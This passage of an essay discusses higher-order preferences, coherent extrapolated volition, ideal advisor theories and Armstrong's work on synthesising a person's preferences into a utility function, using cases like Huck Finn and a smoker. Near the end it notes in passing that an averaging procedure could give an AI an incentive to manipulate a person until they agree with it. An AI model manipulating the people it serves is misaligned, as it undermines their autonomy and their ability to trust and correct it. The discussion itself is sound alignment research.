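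Politics had a much larger influence than in the original study (0.35 against 0.04 on a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1). The general preference for good changes was smaller than before (0.20 against 0.39) and varied between stories. When a police officer changed for the better, 79% of participants credited his true self, compared with 50% when he changed for the worse. The pattern was reversed in a story about a boss, with 44% crediting the true self for a change for the better and 59% for a change for the worse.

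The third of the original studies comes closest to Huck because it describes a divided person. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded on reflection that this was wrong. Liberals tended to count only the accepting belief as part of the man's true self, and conservatives only the disapproving one. If people identified the true self with reflection, they would have included both beliefs, and if they identified it with feeling, they would have included neither. Lee and Feldman did not repeat this study, so their larger sample supports the general pattern but not this result.

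The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Knobe and Roedder that used a story loosely based on Huck. A man in a racist society believes that he should favour his own race, but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. He wishes he could stop feeling that pull, so he disowns it more explicitly than Huck does. Participants still tended to say that he *valued* racial equality. When the story was reversed, so that a believer in equality felt an unwelcome pull towards discrimination, they tended to say that he did not value discrimination. Watson's theory treats the two men alike, since both act against their considered judgement. It therefore seems wrong as an account of how people ordinarily use the word "value", though Watson could reply that he was describing how agents work, not how observers talk about them.

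These experiments weaken any argument that Huck should follow his sympathy because it is his true self. Readers may find that premise obvious because they already think he should help Jim. A slave owner reading the same chapter would probably have seen Huck's conscience as his true self and his sympathy as a lapse. The same doubt applies to anyone who disapproves of smoking and treats John's wish to stop as his true self.

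But observers' values don't fully determine their answers, since conservatives still rated the liberal changes above the middle of the scale. The experiments also don't settle which part of a person should prevail, because participants were judging what someone is like deep down. When a liberal and a conservative disagree about a man's true self, they are partly disagreeing about homosexuality, and one of them may be right about that. The results don't affect Bennett's case against Huck's conscience, which rests on the claim that slavery is wrong and doesn't involve a true self.

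It may also be a mistake to look for the true self on one side of an inner conflict. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's example of Mark Pierpont, who was attracted to men and devoted to the "ex-gay" movement. The writer Noah Millman responded that, from Pierpont's own point of view, the real Pierpont was the one in conflict. Both the desires and the repression came from him. This is also the most accurate description of Huck, though it gives neither side authority over the other.

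### The case for keeping the higher level in charge

Defenders of higher-order values can argue from what reflection makes possible, without claiming that it reveals the true self. When John reflects, he can consider how strong his craving is, how it harms him and what he would miss without it. The craving itself includes no assessment of anything, so he can weigh both sides of a conflict only by reflecting. Someone who lets lower-order desires take control gives up the means of noticing that this was a mistake.

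Sympathy is also unreliable in ways that Huck's story doesn't show. Huck pities Jim after weeks together on a raft, but he might have felt little for a stranger. Bennett describes a sick child who clings screaming to his mother when the doctor arrives. If she acted on sympathy alone, she would hold him close and send the doctor away. Bennett thinks principles can help people act on their best feelings when they are tired, angry or depressed and don't feel them. Huck's plan to do whatever comes handiest turns out well because he is kind, but the same plan might have led Ruth to act on her envy when her sister asked for a loan.

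An even stronger argument starts from the agent's own position. A person can't follow the rule "obey your condemned desires when they are better than your principles", because anyone who saw that a desire was better would no longer condemn it. Huck's failure to report Jim felt like weakness to him, just as losing their nerve did to some SS men and smoking the next cigarette does to John. People can only decide using their best judgement, and telling them to distrust it whenever they feel a strong pull the other way would help some people in Huck's position but harm a great many smokers.

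This case supports reflection as a process much more than it supports the conclusions a person has reached. The higher level deserves authority because it can take the lower one into account, so its claim is weak when it hasn't done so. Huck never asked what he might learn about slavery from his sickness in the canoe. He treated the feeling as an obstacle instead of evidence, so his conscience lacked the advantage that was supposed to justify its authority. Defenders of that authority must also concede that some people act better by failing to live up to their principles, and may be unable to know it at the time.

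Bennett accepts both sides of this. He won't give his sympathies a "blank cheque", and thinks a soldier fighting Hitler would have been right not to let the horrors of particular battles turn him into a pacifist. Yet he is sure that his own morality could be improved, even though he can't call any part of it bad while he still accepts it. He counts a change as an improvement if he would be glad of it afterwards. Being glad afterwards can't be enough by itself, because Gandhi would also be perfectly satisfied after taking the pill that made him want to kill, and Edwards expected the saints to be delighted.

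## Fred's wish to kill Steve and the person he wishes he were

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, like Bennett's test for moral improvement, relies on what people would think after changing. But in Yudkowsky's proposal, the only changes that count are learning more, thinking better, or becoming more like someone they already wish to be.

### A diamond and a murder

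Yudkowsky's examples feature a hunter-gatherer called Fred. In one of them, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. Fred would be disappointed with A and would predictably wish he had chosen B. To help him, a friend only has to correct his belief about where the diamond is and doesn't have to change any of his desires.

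In the harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and that someone has to stop him. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind, where we discover that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the rest is rationalisation. Yet Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He even hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and his wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth. If we work out what Fred would think with less hatred, we find that he would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. (He would refuse to kill Steve in any case, for Steve's sake. He is only asking whether doing it would help Fred.)

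Fred is also wrong about his own motive. But telling him the truth might not change his mind, because he could admit to the hatred and still insist that Steve is dangerous. Reducing the hatred is a better test. If a calmer Fred would still want Steve dead, his concern for Steve's victims was a real reason.

As with Ruth's envy, let δ be Fred's hatred and S his goal system. In the box case, we keep S and correct a belief. In the murder case, we ask what S − δ, his goal system without the hatred, would choose, because Fred ranks that system above S. Ruth's higher-order ranking established only that she would rather be different, while Fred's also determines which goal system's choices count.

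### The clauses

Yudkowsky calls his proposal coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. To extrapolate is to work out what people would want after specified improvements, and the AI would act where the results for humanity as a whole agree. Most of the clauses in his definition need only a short explanation:

- *If we knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
- *Thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The clause also covers thinking better.
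- *Had grown up farther together.* People develop by dealing with each other, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* If humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* This isn't a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.
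- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" covers Fred's hatred. It can add desires as well as remove them. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a sociopath, Anthony, who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we wish we were. The clause can also make a person's choices easier or harder to predict. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, but someone unsure what kind of person to be could make thousands of later decisions differently.

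This clause on its own would be a disaster for Huckleberry Finn, who despises his sympathy for Jim and would wish it away. Yudkowsky needs the other clauses to correct Huck's principles, and he wants the extrapolation to go far enough for people to discover that some practice they consider normal, as many once considered slavery, is a crime.

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" applies a person's higher-order values to the extrapolation procedure. Before working out what Fred wants done, the AI checks whether he would want each of his desires taken into account. This is a separate requirement because a person can be happy to have a desire and still not want it to count. Ruth might be content to stay competitive but not want her competitiveness to influence an AI's plans for her office.

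### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an AI can trust an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is high when the result is unpredictable, random or too hard to compute. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has some spread.
- *Muddle* is high when the person's wishes contradict each other, so that they would complain whatever they got.
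- *Distance* is how difficult it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how far the extrapolation departs from firm steps. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

| | Spread | Muddle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
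| The boxes | None: Fred would always choose B if he knew | None, unless he refuses to consider that he could be wrong and would still be indignant at an empty box | Short |
| The murder | Low, if a less hateful Fred would predictably reject the plan | High at present: he would resent anyone who stopped him, and later be horrified if nobody had | Medium |

Yudkowsky calls the murder case medium-distance, but the other two entries in that row are inferences from his definitions. He adds that if people routinely altered their own minds, we would probably think of Fred's regret about Steve the way we think of his regret about the box, and call the distance short.

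A framing effect would count as muddle. Suppose that Fred chooses one programme in the disease problem under one wording and the other programme under the other wording. Whichever programme he gets, he has rejected it under one of the wordings. If he realised that both wordings describe the same programmes, but his final choice then depended on his mood, the muddle would have become spread.

A disowned desire creates distance, because the person's decision differs from what they would want after changing. It need not create muddle. Ruth, for example, has consistent preferences about her sister's shop, and the distance is short because she would readily agree that she would be better off without the envy. But Fred's wrong guess about the diamond also opens a gap between decision and volition, so distance alone can't distinguish a disowned desire from an error of fact. They differ in what would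 close the gap, which is information for Fred and, for Ruth, losing the envy she doesn't want to be part of her.

Yudkowsky also proposes that high spread and distance should weaken "do this" instructions much faster than "don't do this" instructions. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, an AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. If spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

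He is stricter with human helpers, because they are bad at predicting what their friends would want and too fond of interfering for their friends' own good. They should not extrapolate far from a friend's current wishes, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision.

### The later version

Yudkowsky expected his essay to stay current for about a month, but later added a note that it had become obsolete in two days. He had been confusing a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a pleasant world. CEV was supposed to be the procedure, a starting point that humanity could use to choose something better. He therefore demoted his rules about how much agreement an AI needs before it acts, because requiring compromise can make it too hard for people to agree on better rules. He warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

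Instead he simplified it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, explains that his later version improves each person in three ways: they know more, consider more arguments, and understand and control themselves better. The third takes the place of Fred's wish to be a better person. In one example, someone believes they want to ban green shoes out of kindness, but would change their mind if they saw a printout of their emotions and found bitterness towards green-shoe wearers. The page acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, and says that coherent extrapolated volition is far too difficult a target for the first advanced AI that anyone builds.

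Arbital also considers how to help someone who has circular preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms on pizza. We could offer all three at once, work out which they would enjoy most, or let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. We could also predict what they would ask for after learning about preference reversals and their own circular preferences. If their answer depended heavily on how we explained this, we would go back to one of the other methods. That is sensible, because the way we explain framing effects can also influence their choice.

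### Advice from an ideal self

Philosophers were imagining idealised versions of people long before anyone proposed that an AI do it. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they could foresee all the consequences of their options. Rosati (1995) called the later versions by John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton "Ideal Advisor" theories. Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions behind such theories, that a person's good must have some connection with what motivates them and that their motives are a better guide when they know the facts. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy.

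Ideal advisor theories can't simply replace a person's desires with those of her informed self. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She has a good reason to look up the times, but her informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. Railton's 1986 theory avoids this problem by asking what her informed self would want her actual self to want.

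"Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) turns David Lewis's account of valuing as desiring to desire into a theory of this kind. Something is a value if we would desire to desire it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis mainly means imagining it as fully as possible. If Fred vividly imagined Steve's death and still wished that he didn't want it, the death would not be a value for him. It is harder to say what Railton's adviser would recommend, because a fully informed Fred, unlike Yudkowsky's extrapolated Fred, might still hate Steve. Knowing all the facts about Steve need not make Fred like him, and Fred's advice would depend on whether he acted on the hatred or on his hope of losing it.

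### One judge for incompatible lives

An ideal adviser has to compare all the lives a person could lead. Rosati calls the required standpoint an unlimited "bird's-eye perspective". Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable.

Suppose Ruth could have entered a convent at eighteen or become a touring singer. Never having known the other life is part of the nun's experience, so an adviser who remembers ten years on stage can't experience the convent as she does. Sobel considers letting the adviser live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and then restoring all the memories. But the nun's contentment may look very different to someone who also remembers the applause, and the process could drive the adviser mad. Ruth's outlook would also change over the years, so there would be a different ideal Ruth for each age, and they may disagree.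 Finally, an adviser who is used to perfection might think the ordinary Ruth so limited that she would be better off dead.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories remove play a basic role in shaping how we value things. Rosati has a related worry about authority. She holds that a person's good must connect with what they care about, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) describes her complaint that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, although people may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that we should count the ideals among the motives. This reply works well for Fred, because his hope of becoming someone without hatred is as much a part of him as the hatred is.

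Defenders can also point out that we compare some lives without having lived them. A contributor to the forum discussion *Against utilitarianism* judges that a day reading a good book is better than a day being beaten up by angry baboons. This example refutes the claim that nobody can compare lives, but Sobel's argument depends only on cases like the nun and the singer.

In a comment on crazy88's post, a writer who is apparently Yudkowsky questions whether having lived a life puts anyone in the best position to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather use his present values to judge an abstract model of each life. No one would then need amnesia, but the nun's life would be judged by someone who may be unable to appreciate it, which was Sobel's original complaint.

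The same comment has a better answer to the worry about death, which it traces to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains and losses. Suppose a perfect life is worth 100, Ruth's actual life 40 and death 0, and that losses count double. To an adviser who has the perfect life, Ruth's life is a loss of 60, which scores −120. If the adviser scores death as 0, because nobody would be left to feel the loss, she will recommend it. But judging outcomes this way can also produce circular preferences, so a coherent extrapolation would have to use the values of the outcomes themselves, which rank Ruth's life above death. Another commenter adds that the adviser could simply recommend making Ruth's life as good as her own.

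crazy88's post proposes settling disagreements among the many Ruths with a parliament, inspired by Nick Bostrom's model for moral uncertainty. The AI would simulate versions of Ruth from different times and along different paths of development, then let some of them vote and trade. It would use the result only to find out what is good for Ruth, not to define it, so the parliament has to be accurate enough to lead to a good future but need not be right in every case. This is a strong reply to Sobel's demand for a perfect judge, but it does less to justify any particular way of choosing the members. The post concedes that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, random selection could produce a parliament of mostly insane members.

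The voting rules can also go badly wrong. A 2023 addition to the Arbital page credits Thomas Cederborg with a flaw in Bostrom's original rules, under which every member has an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of members want to make everyone else suffer, which the others consider 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. If a good outcome is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the others can expect

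0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

if negotiations fail. They would do slightly better by giving the cruel 1% all the resources in exchange for not hurting them. The example is about a whole population, but the same could happen in a parliament of Freds with one member who never stopped hating. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use the rule.

### Ideal selves who disagree

A parliament assumes that we know which ideal selves belong in it. But the same person could become many different ideal selves, and there may be no fact about which of them has the best claim to speak for the person. Consider what happens to Huck if we apply Yudkowsky's improvements in a different order:

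1. We start by removing the desires he condemns, so he loses his sympathy for Jim. We then teach him everything about slavery. He learns how much Jim suffers, but is no longer moved by it and keeps his rule about property.
2. We start with the facts. Because Huck still has his sympathy, learning how much Jim suffers makes him give up the rule. He no longer condemns the sympathy, so we leave it in place.

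Both Hucks know the same facts and approve of themselves. We can't check which version preserved Huck's real values, because we idealised him to find out what his conflicting attitudes amount to. We could check only if those values were stored somewhere in his head, like the goal in a paperclip machine's program. We also can't ask the improved Huck to choose the order, because each version would presumably be glad of the order that produced him. The present Huck might well choose the first.

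One reply is that such differences will mostly disappear with enough reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm hope for some convergence between people, for instance if worshippers of Jesus and of Allah learned that neither exists. But new information settles that disagreement, as it does for Fred's boxes, so the example gives us less reason to expect agreement between people who know the same facts and care about different things.

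Yudkowsky accepts that there may be several end points, each the best by its own standards. He would look for one that clearly stands out, and if none does, he doesn't mind which we reach as long as it is a good place to live. That attitude is reasonable when little is at stake, but it is much less reassuring for Jim, whose freedom depends on which version of Huck we consult.

A more modest defence treats ideal selves as advisers whose opinions a person can weigh but need not obey. Vague standards can still rule things out. If almost every plausible version of Fred is horrified by the murder, the actual Fred has a good reason to reconsider, even if those versions disagree about much else. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what an informed self could reasonably want us to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to us. This fits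 Yudkowsky's caution about distance, since an ideal self whose reasons we could never understand would be a poor adviser. But such advisers do not define what is good for Fred, so he must still decide what to do when they disagree.

### Conditions that are themselves preferences

All these theories need a list of ideal conditions, such as full information, careful reasoning, and enough time without pressure. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that these conditions are themselves higher-order preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life, and Franklin and colleagues cite the gadget experiments by Lee, Amir and Ariely as evidence that emotional choices can be more consistent. A theorist who defines Fred's good as what he would want after calm reflection has already favoured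 his calm preferences over his angry ones.

Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people as they wish openly accepts this dependence. But the procedure still has to start somewhere. Let E be a set of conditions for reflection, and let W(E) be the conditions that Fred would choose after reflecting under E. The clause requires conditions that he would choose again:

W(E) = E.

Suppose that after reflecting calmly, Fred trusts calm reflection, but after reflecting in anger, he thinks calm people are cowards who deceive themselves. Both sets of conditions satisfy the equation, but Fred would spare Steve only after calm reflection.

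One way to choose between them is to ask the present Fred, who hopes to stop hating people and would presumably choose the calm conditions. But this gives his present higher-order preferences special authority, which leads to the regress of endorsement. It also assumes that those preferences should take priority. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak higher-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one, and Fred's hope of becoming a celestial being may be only a pleasant daydream. In Yudkowsky's story, though, his wish to be free of hatred gets stronger over the years, which is some evidence that it is more than a daydream.

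Yudkowsky's best reply is that no method for working out what people want can start from nothing. The first set of conditions only has to be good enough to help people find a better one, much as people can use imperfect reasoning to find mistakes in their reasoning. This is plausible if most reasonable starting points lead to similar results, but it doesn't solve the problem of a bad starting point that leads people to keep endorsing it. Someone who abandoned ideal selves and worked directly from Fred's present preferences would still have to decide how much weight to give his higher-order ones.

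The circularity also matters less for some conditions than for others. We can justify telling Fred where the diamond is because he already wants it, whatever he thinks about calm and anger. Even this has exceptions, since someone reading a detective novel doesn't want to know the murderer's name in advance. That justification doesn't work for reducing Fred's hatred, because the hatred is one of the desires he already has, and if he keeps it, he gets what he wants when Steve dies.

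Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should listen more readily to "don't" than to "do" gives Steve some protection, because an AI unsure which version of Fred to believe would at least not help with the murder. The rule is less reliable for Huck, whose conscience consists mainly of prohibitions. An AI that followed his conscience would tell him not to lie to the slave hunters.

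## Building one utility function from a person's conflicting preferences

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into one utility function that an AI could pursue for that person. It starts from the preferences the person has now, including preferences about their own preferences, rather than those of an ideal self.

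In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explains why he doesn't aim for reflective equilibrium. Equilibrium only requires that a person approve of their own preferences, so those preferences could change a great deal before the person reaches it. People with very simple preferences, or none, reach it easily. Armstrong is also suspicious of convergence, which Yudkowsky's proposal relies on. If many different people ended up with similar values, Armstrong would take it as a sign that the process had discarded much of what they cared about.

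He therefore wants an adequate result rather than an ideal one. His earlier essay, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, sets two conditions. The result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value must have a strong influence on it unless the person's other values firmly oppose that influence.

### Why watching John is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an AI can't work out what people want from what they do without further assumptions. They model a person as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those numbers into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases. The AI sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts at once.

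Suppose John, the smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke, has two possible actions, and he always smokes. At least four accounts of him fit:

| John's planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What John does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smokes |
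| Weak-willed: adds 3 to anything that relieves a craving, then takes the higher | 0 | 2 | Smokes |

The first three rows use a method that Armstrong and Mindermann apply to any behaviour. The fourth is closest to what John would say about himself. Nothing he does with his cigarettes is evidence for it over the others, and further observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what he would do in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with his behaviour, since a planner that ignores rewards can be paired with any of them.

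The accounts call for different kinds of help. In the first, John has never made a mistake, so a helpful AI would keep him supplied with cigarettes. In the second, everything he does is a mistake, so the AI should work against whatever he appears to pursue. Without some assumption about how rational he is, the AI can't rule out that its policy harms him at least half as much as the worst policy it could have chosen.

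Scientists often have too many theories that fit their data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest account that fits John's behaviour, and run it. The output is his behaviour.
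2. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the first three accounts. For the rational one, the program assigns 1 to whatever John does and 0 to everything else, then adds a planner that picks the highest number.
3. Each of those accounts is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns any account into its opposite. So even if the AI found the correct account of John, an account in which he wanted exactly the reverse would be about as simple.

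Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is considerably longer than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. It would have to record how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They acknowledge that this is only a conjecture, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it. The proofs do assume a programming language in which the conversions are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of John is a single character, but only if they already knew the correct account.

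People work out each other's wishes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions", and hold that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. Once an AI has some of these assumptions, it can learn about a person's preferences from their behaviour. For instance, other researchers have assumed that people may discount the future hyperbolically, and then estimated a person's impatience and preferences together.

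Asking John what he wants doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour that needs interpreting. He might say "I wish I didn't want this" because he means it, or because he says the opposite of what he thinks. Taking him at his word requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable, but someone has to build it into the AI.

### From fragments to a function

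Armstrong's own normative assumption is that a person's preferences are in their mental models, the small pictures of the world they use to think about a choice. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he gives the example of someone who is going to see a film and would like a friend to come. The model contains the film, the two people and very little else. He calls a preference like this a *partial preference* because it compares situations that differ in one respect and leaves the rest of the universe unspecified.

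The procedure then has five steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences, for example by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change how they think.
2. Give each one a weight for how strongly they hold it.
3. Let their higher-order preferences raise or lower those weights.
4. Combine the weighted preferences into a single utility function.
5. If the person has preferences about how to do the combining, change step 4 to suit them.

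Armstrong thinks the first step matters most, although other people have stronger opinions about the fourth. The first step is also an empirical problem. If a scientist says a brain pattern represents hunger, but it occurs only when the person is having sex, the scientist has misread it. An AI would need to pass many such checks before it could say that John was thinking about his lungs.

*Full toy model for preference learning* (Armstrong, October 2019) covers the later steps, using the example of a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot prefers some placements to others, and it also thinks that only its preferences about the bins should matter. Armstrong gives this higher-order preference more weight than either of the robot's two preferences about the conveyor belt, so it reduces the weight of both to zero. A weaker higher-order preference would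 have left them with some weight.

However, the weight given to a disowned preference can't fall below zero. Armstrong distinguishes "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". The third reduces the influence of the first without supporting the second. Similarly, John's wish to be rid of his craving can cancel the craving, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to make cigarettes taste disgusting.

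Even the apparently simple act of adding preferences together caused trouble. Armstrong first turned each partial preference into a set of utilities for every option, then added them up, and in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* he reports that this fails. Suppose Ruth prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and coffee to milk, all equally strongly. Each comparison gives ½ to the winner, −½ to the loser and 0 to the other drinks:

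- Tea: ½
- Coffee: −½ + ½ + ½ = ½

Tea and coffee come out equal, although Ruth prefers tea in the only comparison between them. This happens because she also prefers coffee to two drinks that were never compared with tea. The toy model instead assigns utilities whose differences fit the stated comparisons as closely as possible. For Ruth, it could assign 2 to tea, 1 to coffee, and 0 to both water and milk.

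Armstrong also treats preferences about oneself differently from preferences about the world. By default, he adds up preferences about the world, such as a wish for a richer country. For preferences about oneself, such as a wish to believe only true things, he uses something close to the lowest score. If honesty scores 8 and loyalty 2, the sum is 10 and the minimum is 2, so under the minimum a person can't make up for losing their loyalty by becoming more honest. He thinks preferences about oneself are more fragile, and he would rather not lose any of them completely.

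### John's craving in numbers

To see how the procedure treats a disowned desire, suppose John has two partial preferences. He prefers to smoke, with a weight of 6, because of his craving, and he prefers to abstain, with a weight of 4, because of his lungs. He also has a higher-order preference against the craving, strong enough to halve the weight of his preference to smoke.

If we ignored the higher-order preference, smoking would score 6 and abstaining 4. Halving the craving first lowers smoking to 3 and leaves abstaining at 4, so John's utility function ranks abstaining higher.

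If we instead combine the two partial preferences first, we get a preference for smoking of 6 − 4 = 2. Applying John's disapproval then halves this to 1, so the function still ranks smoking higher. Halving a lead can never reverse it, so a higher-order preference applied after the addition can't change what John should do.

The order makes no difference if the AI records which part of the total came from the craving, since it can go back and halve that part. Armstrong's 2019 agenda avoids the problem in another way. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises it, the AI sorts preferences into levels and works from the top down, so disapproval always comes before the desire it is about.

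Armstrong's earlier essay used a different rule. People's values can refer to one another in a circle, which leaves no top level to start from. He therefore put the values in every possible order, let each one affect only those that came after it, and averaged the resulting weights. John's craving, his concern for his lungs and his disapproval can come in six orders. In three of them, the disapproval comes before the craving and reduces its weight to 3. In the other three, it comes after the craving, whose weight stays at 6. The craving's average weight is 4.5, which is more than 4.

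| Procedure | Smoking's lead over abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the higher-order preference | 6 − 4 = 2 | Smoke |
| Halve the craving, then combine | 3 − 4 = −1 | Abstain |
| Combine, then halve | (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 | Smoke |
| Average over every order | 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 | Smoke |

John's preferences are the same in every row. The case is close with these numbers, and if his lungs had a weight of 5, the result in the last row would also be to abstain. But people tend to agonise over close cases, and in those the answer can depend on a technical decision that John has never heard of and would probably have no opinion about.

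### What happens to a framing effect

Ruth's choice of train needs different treatment. Suppose she prefers the express with a weight of 3 when she reads how often each train is on time, and the stopping train with a weight of 2 when she reads how often each is late. She has no wish to lose either preference, so step 3 changes nothing.

In the toy model, Armstrong deals with such differences before step 3. He asks the robot about each preference in many phrasings, groups the questions that mean the same thing, and records the average weight and the spread around it. If a preference for the express counts as positive, Ruth's average is (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5, a slight preference for the express. Averaging turns her strong reaction to each notice into noise around a weak preference that she never expressed.

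The average depends on which wordings the AI happens to try. If it adds a second question about punctuality and gets the same answer, the average is (3 + 3 − 2) / 3 ≈ 1.3. If it adds a second question about delays instead, the average is (3 − 2 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.3, and Ruth now prefers the stopping train. Armstrong's toy model assumes that a learning algorithm will recognise which differences in phrasing are unimportant. This is reasonable when the differences are random, but framing effects shift answers in a predictable direction, so collecting more answers doesn't cancel them out.

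One of the robot's possible higher-order preferences would help by making the AI trust a preference less when the answers vary. The AI would subtract the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) from the preference's weight. Ruth's spread is 2.5 and her average is only 0.5, so the weight of her preference would drop to zero. The AI would conclude that she has no preference between the trains, which seems more accurate than a slight liking for the express. But the AI needs Ruth's higher-order preference only to learn that unstable answers should count for less, whereas it learns from John's disapproval which of his desires to give less weight.

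Armstrong discusses a similar case in the earlier essay, where a person has never thought about liposuction. They will be against it if the first description they hear begins "lazy people can cheat by", but they won't mind it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". He would have the AI predict how strongly the person would object in each of many possible futures, and take the average. He leaves out futures in which the person never forms a view or the AI has influenced them unduly. He admits that he hasn't yet established which futures those are, although the result depends on it.

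He also acknowledges that if the objection is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 10, averaging makes the AI act on a weight of 5. The AI then pursues values the person doesn't have in either future. If the person also wants to agree with their AI, the AI has an incentive to manipulate them until they do.

The two faults can also occur together. John's disapproval of his craving may depend on the wording. If it lowers the craving's weight by 3 under one wording and by nothing under another, the average reduction is 1.5. The craving then has a weight of 4.5 and outweighs his concern for his lungs even in the top-down version, so a framing effect in the higher-order preference has reversed the decision about smoking.

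### Moving the conflict up a level

In 2023, the alignment researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar objected that higher-order preferences don't resolve a person's conflicts. They argued that adding these preferences mostly moves the conflict up a level, where people are no more consistent, and that there may be many stable end points with no reason to prefer one over another.

John's case can show what they have in mind. Suppose he has two higher-order preferences, each with an initial weight of 3. The puritan one wants him to be rid of the craving. The easygoing one wants him to stop policing his pleasures, and so disapproves of the puritan one, which disapproves of it in return. If each takes its own final weight off the other, the final weights must satisfy

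puritan = 3 − easygoing and easygoing = 3 − puritan.

These are the same equation, and any two weights that add up to 3 satisfy it. If the puritan preference ends up with all 3, the craving falls from 6 to 3 and John should abstain. If it ends up with nothing, the craving stays at 6 and he should smoke. Each of these states is stable by its own standards, just as both versions of Huckleberry Finn approved of themselves. Under Armstrong's averaging rule, the puritan preference gets 3 if we start with it and 0 if we start with the other, so it gets 1.5 on average, and John smokes. But that is one of infinitely many solutions, and it comes from the rule rather than from John.

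Armstrong could accept nearly all of this, because he says he is constructing a person's values, not discovering them. He told the Future of Life Institute that no single process is fundamentally right, and that any method involves many choices, which he prefers to write down where others can see them. He wants these choices not to matter much. If a small change in the process could lead to disaster, he would conclude that something was wrong with the whole approach. This position is consistent, and it suits people who form many of their preferences only when someone asks. But his standard of "adequate" rules out disasters, and John's dilemma isn't one, so saying that either result is good enough doesn't answer John's question.

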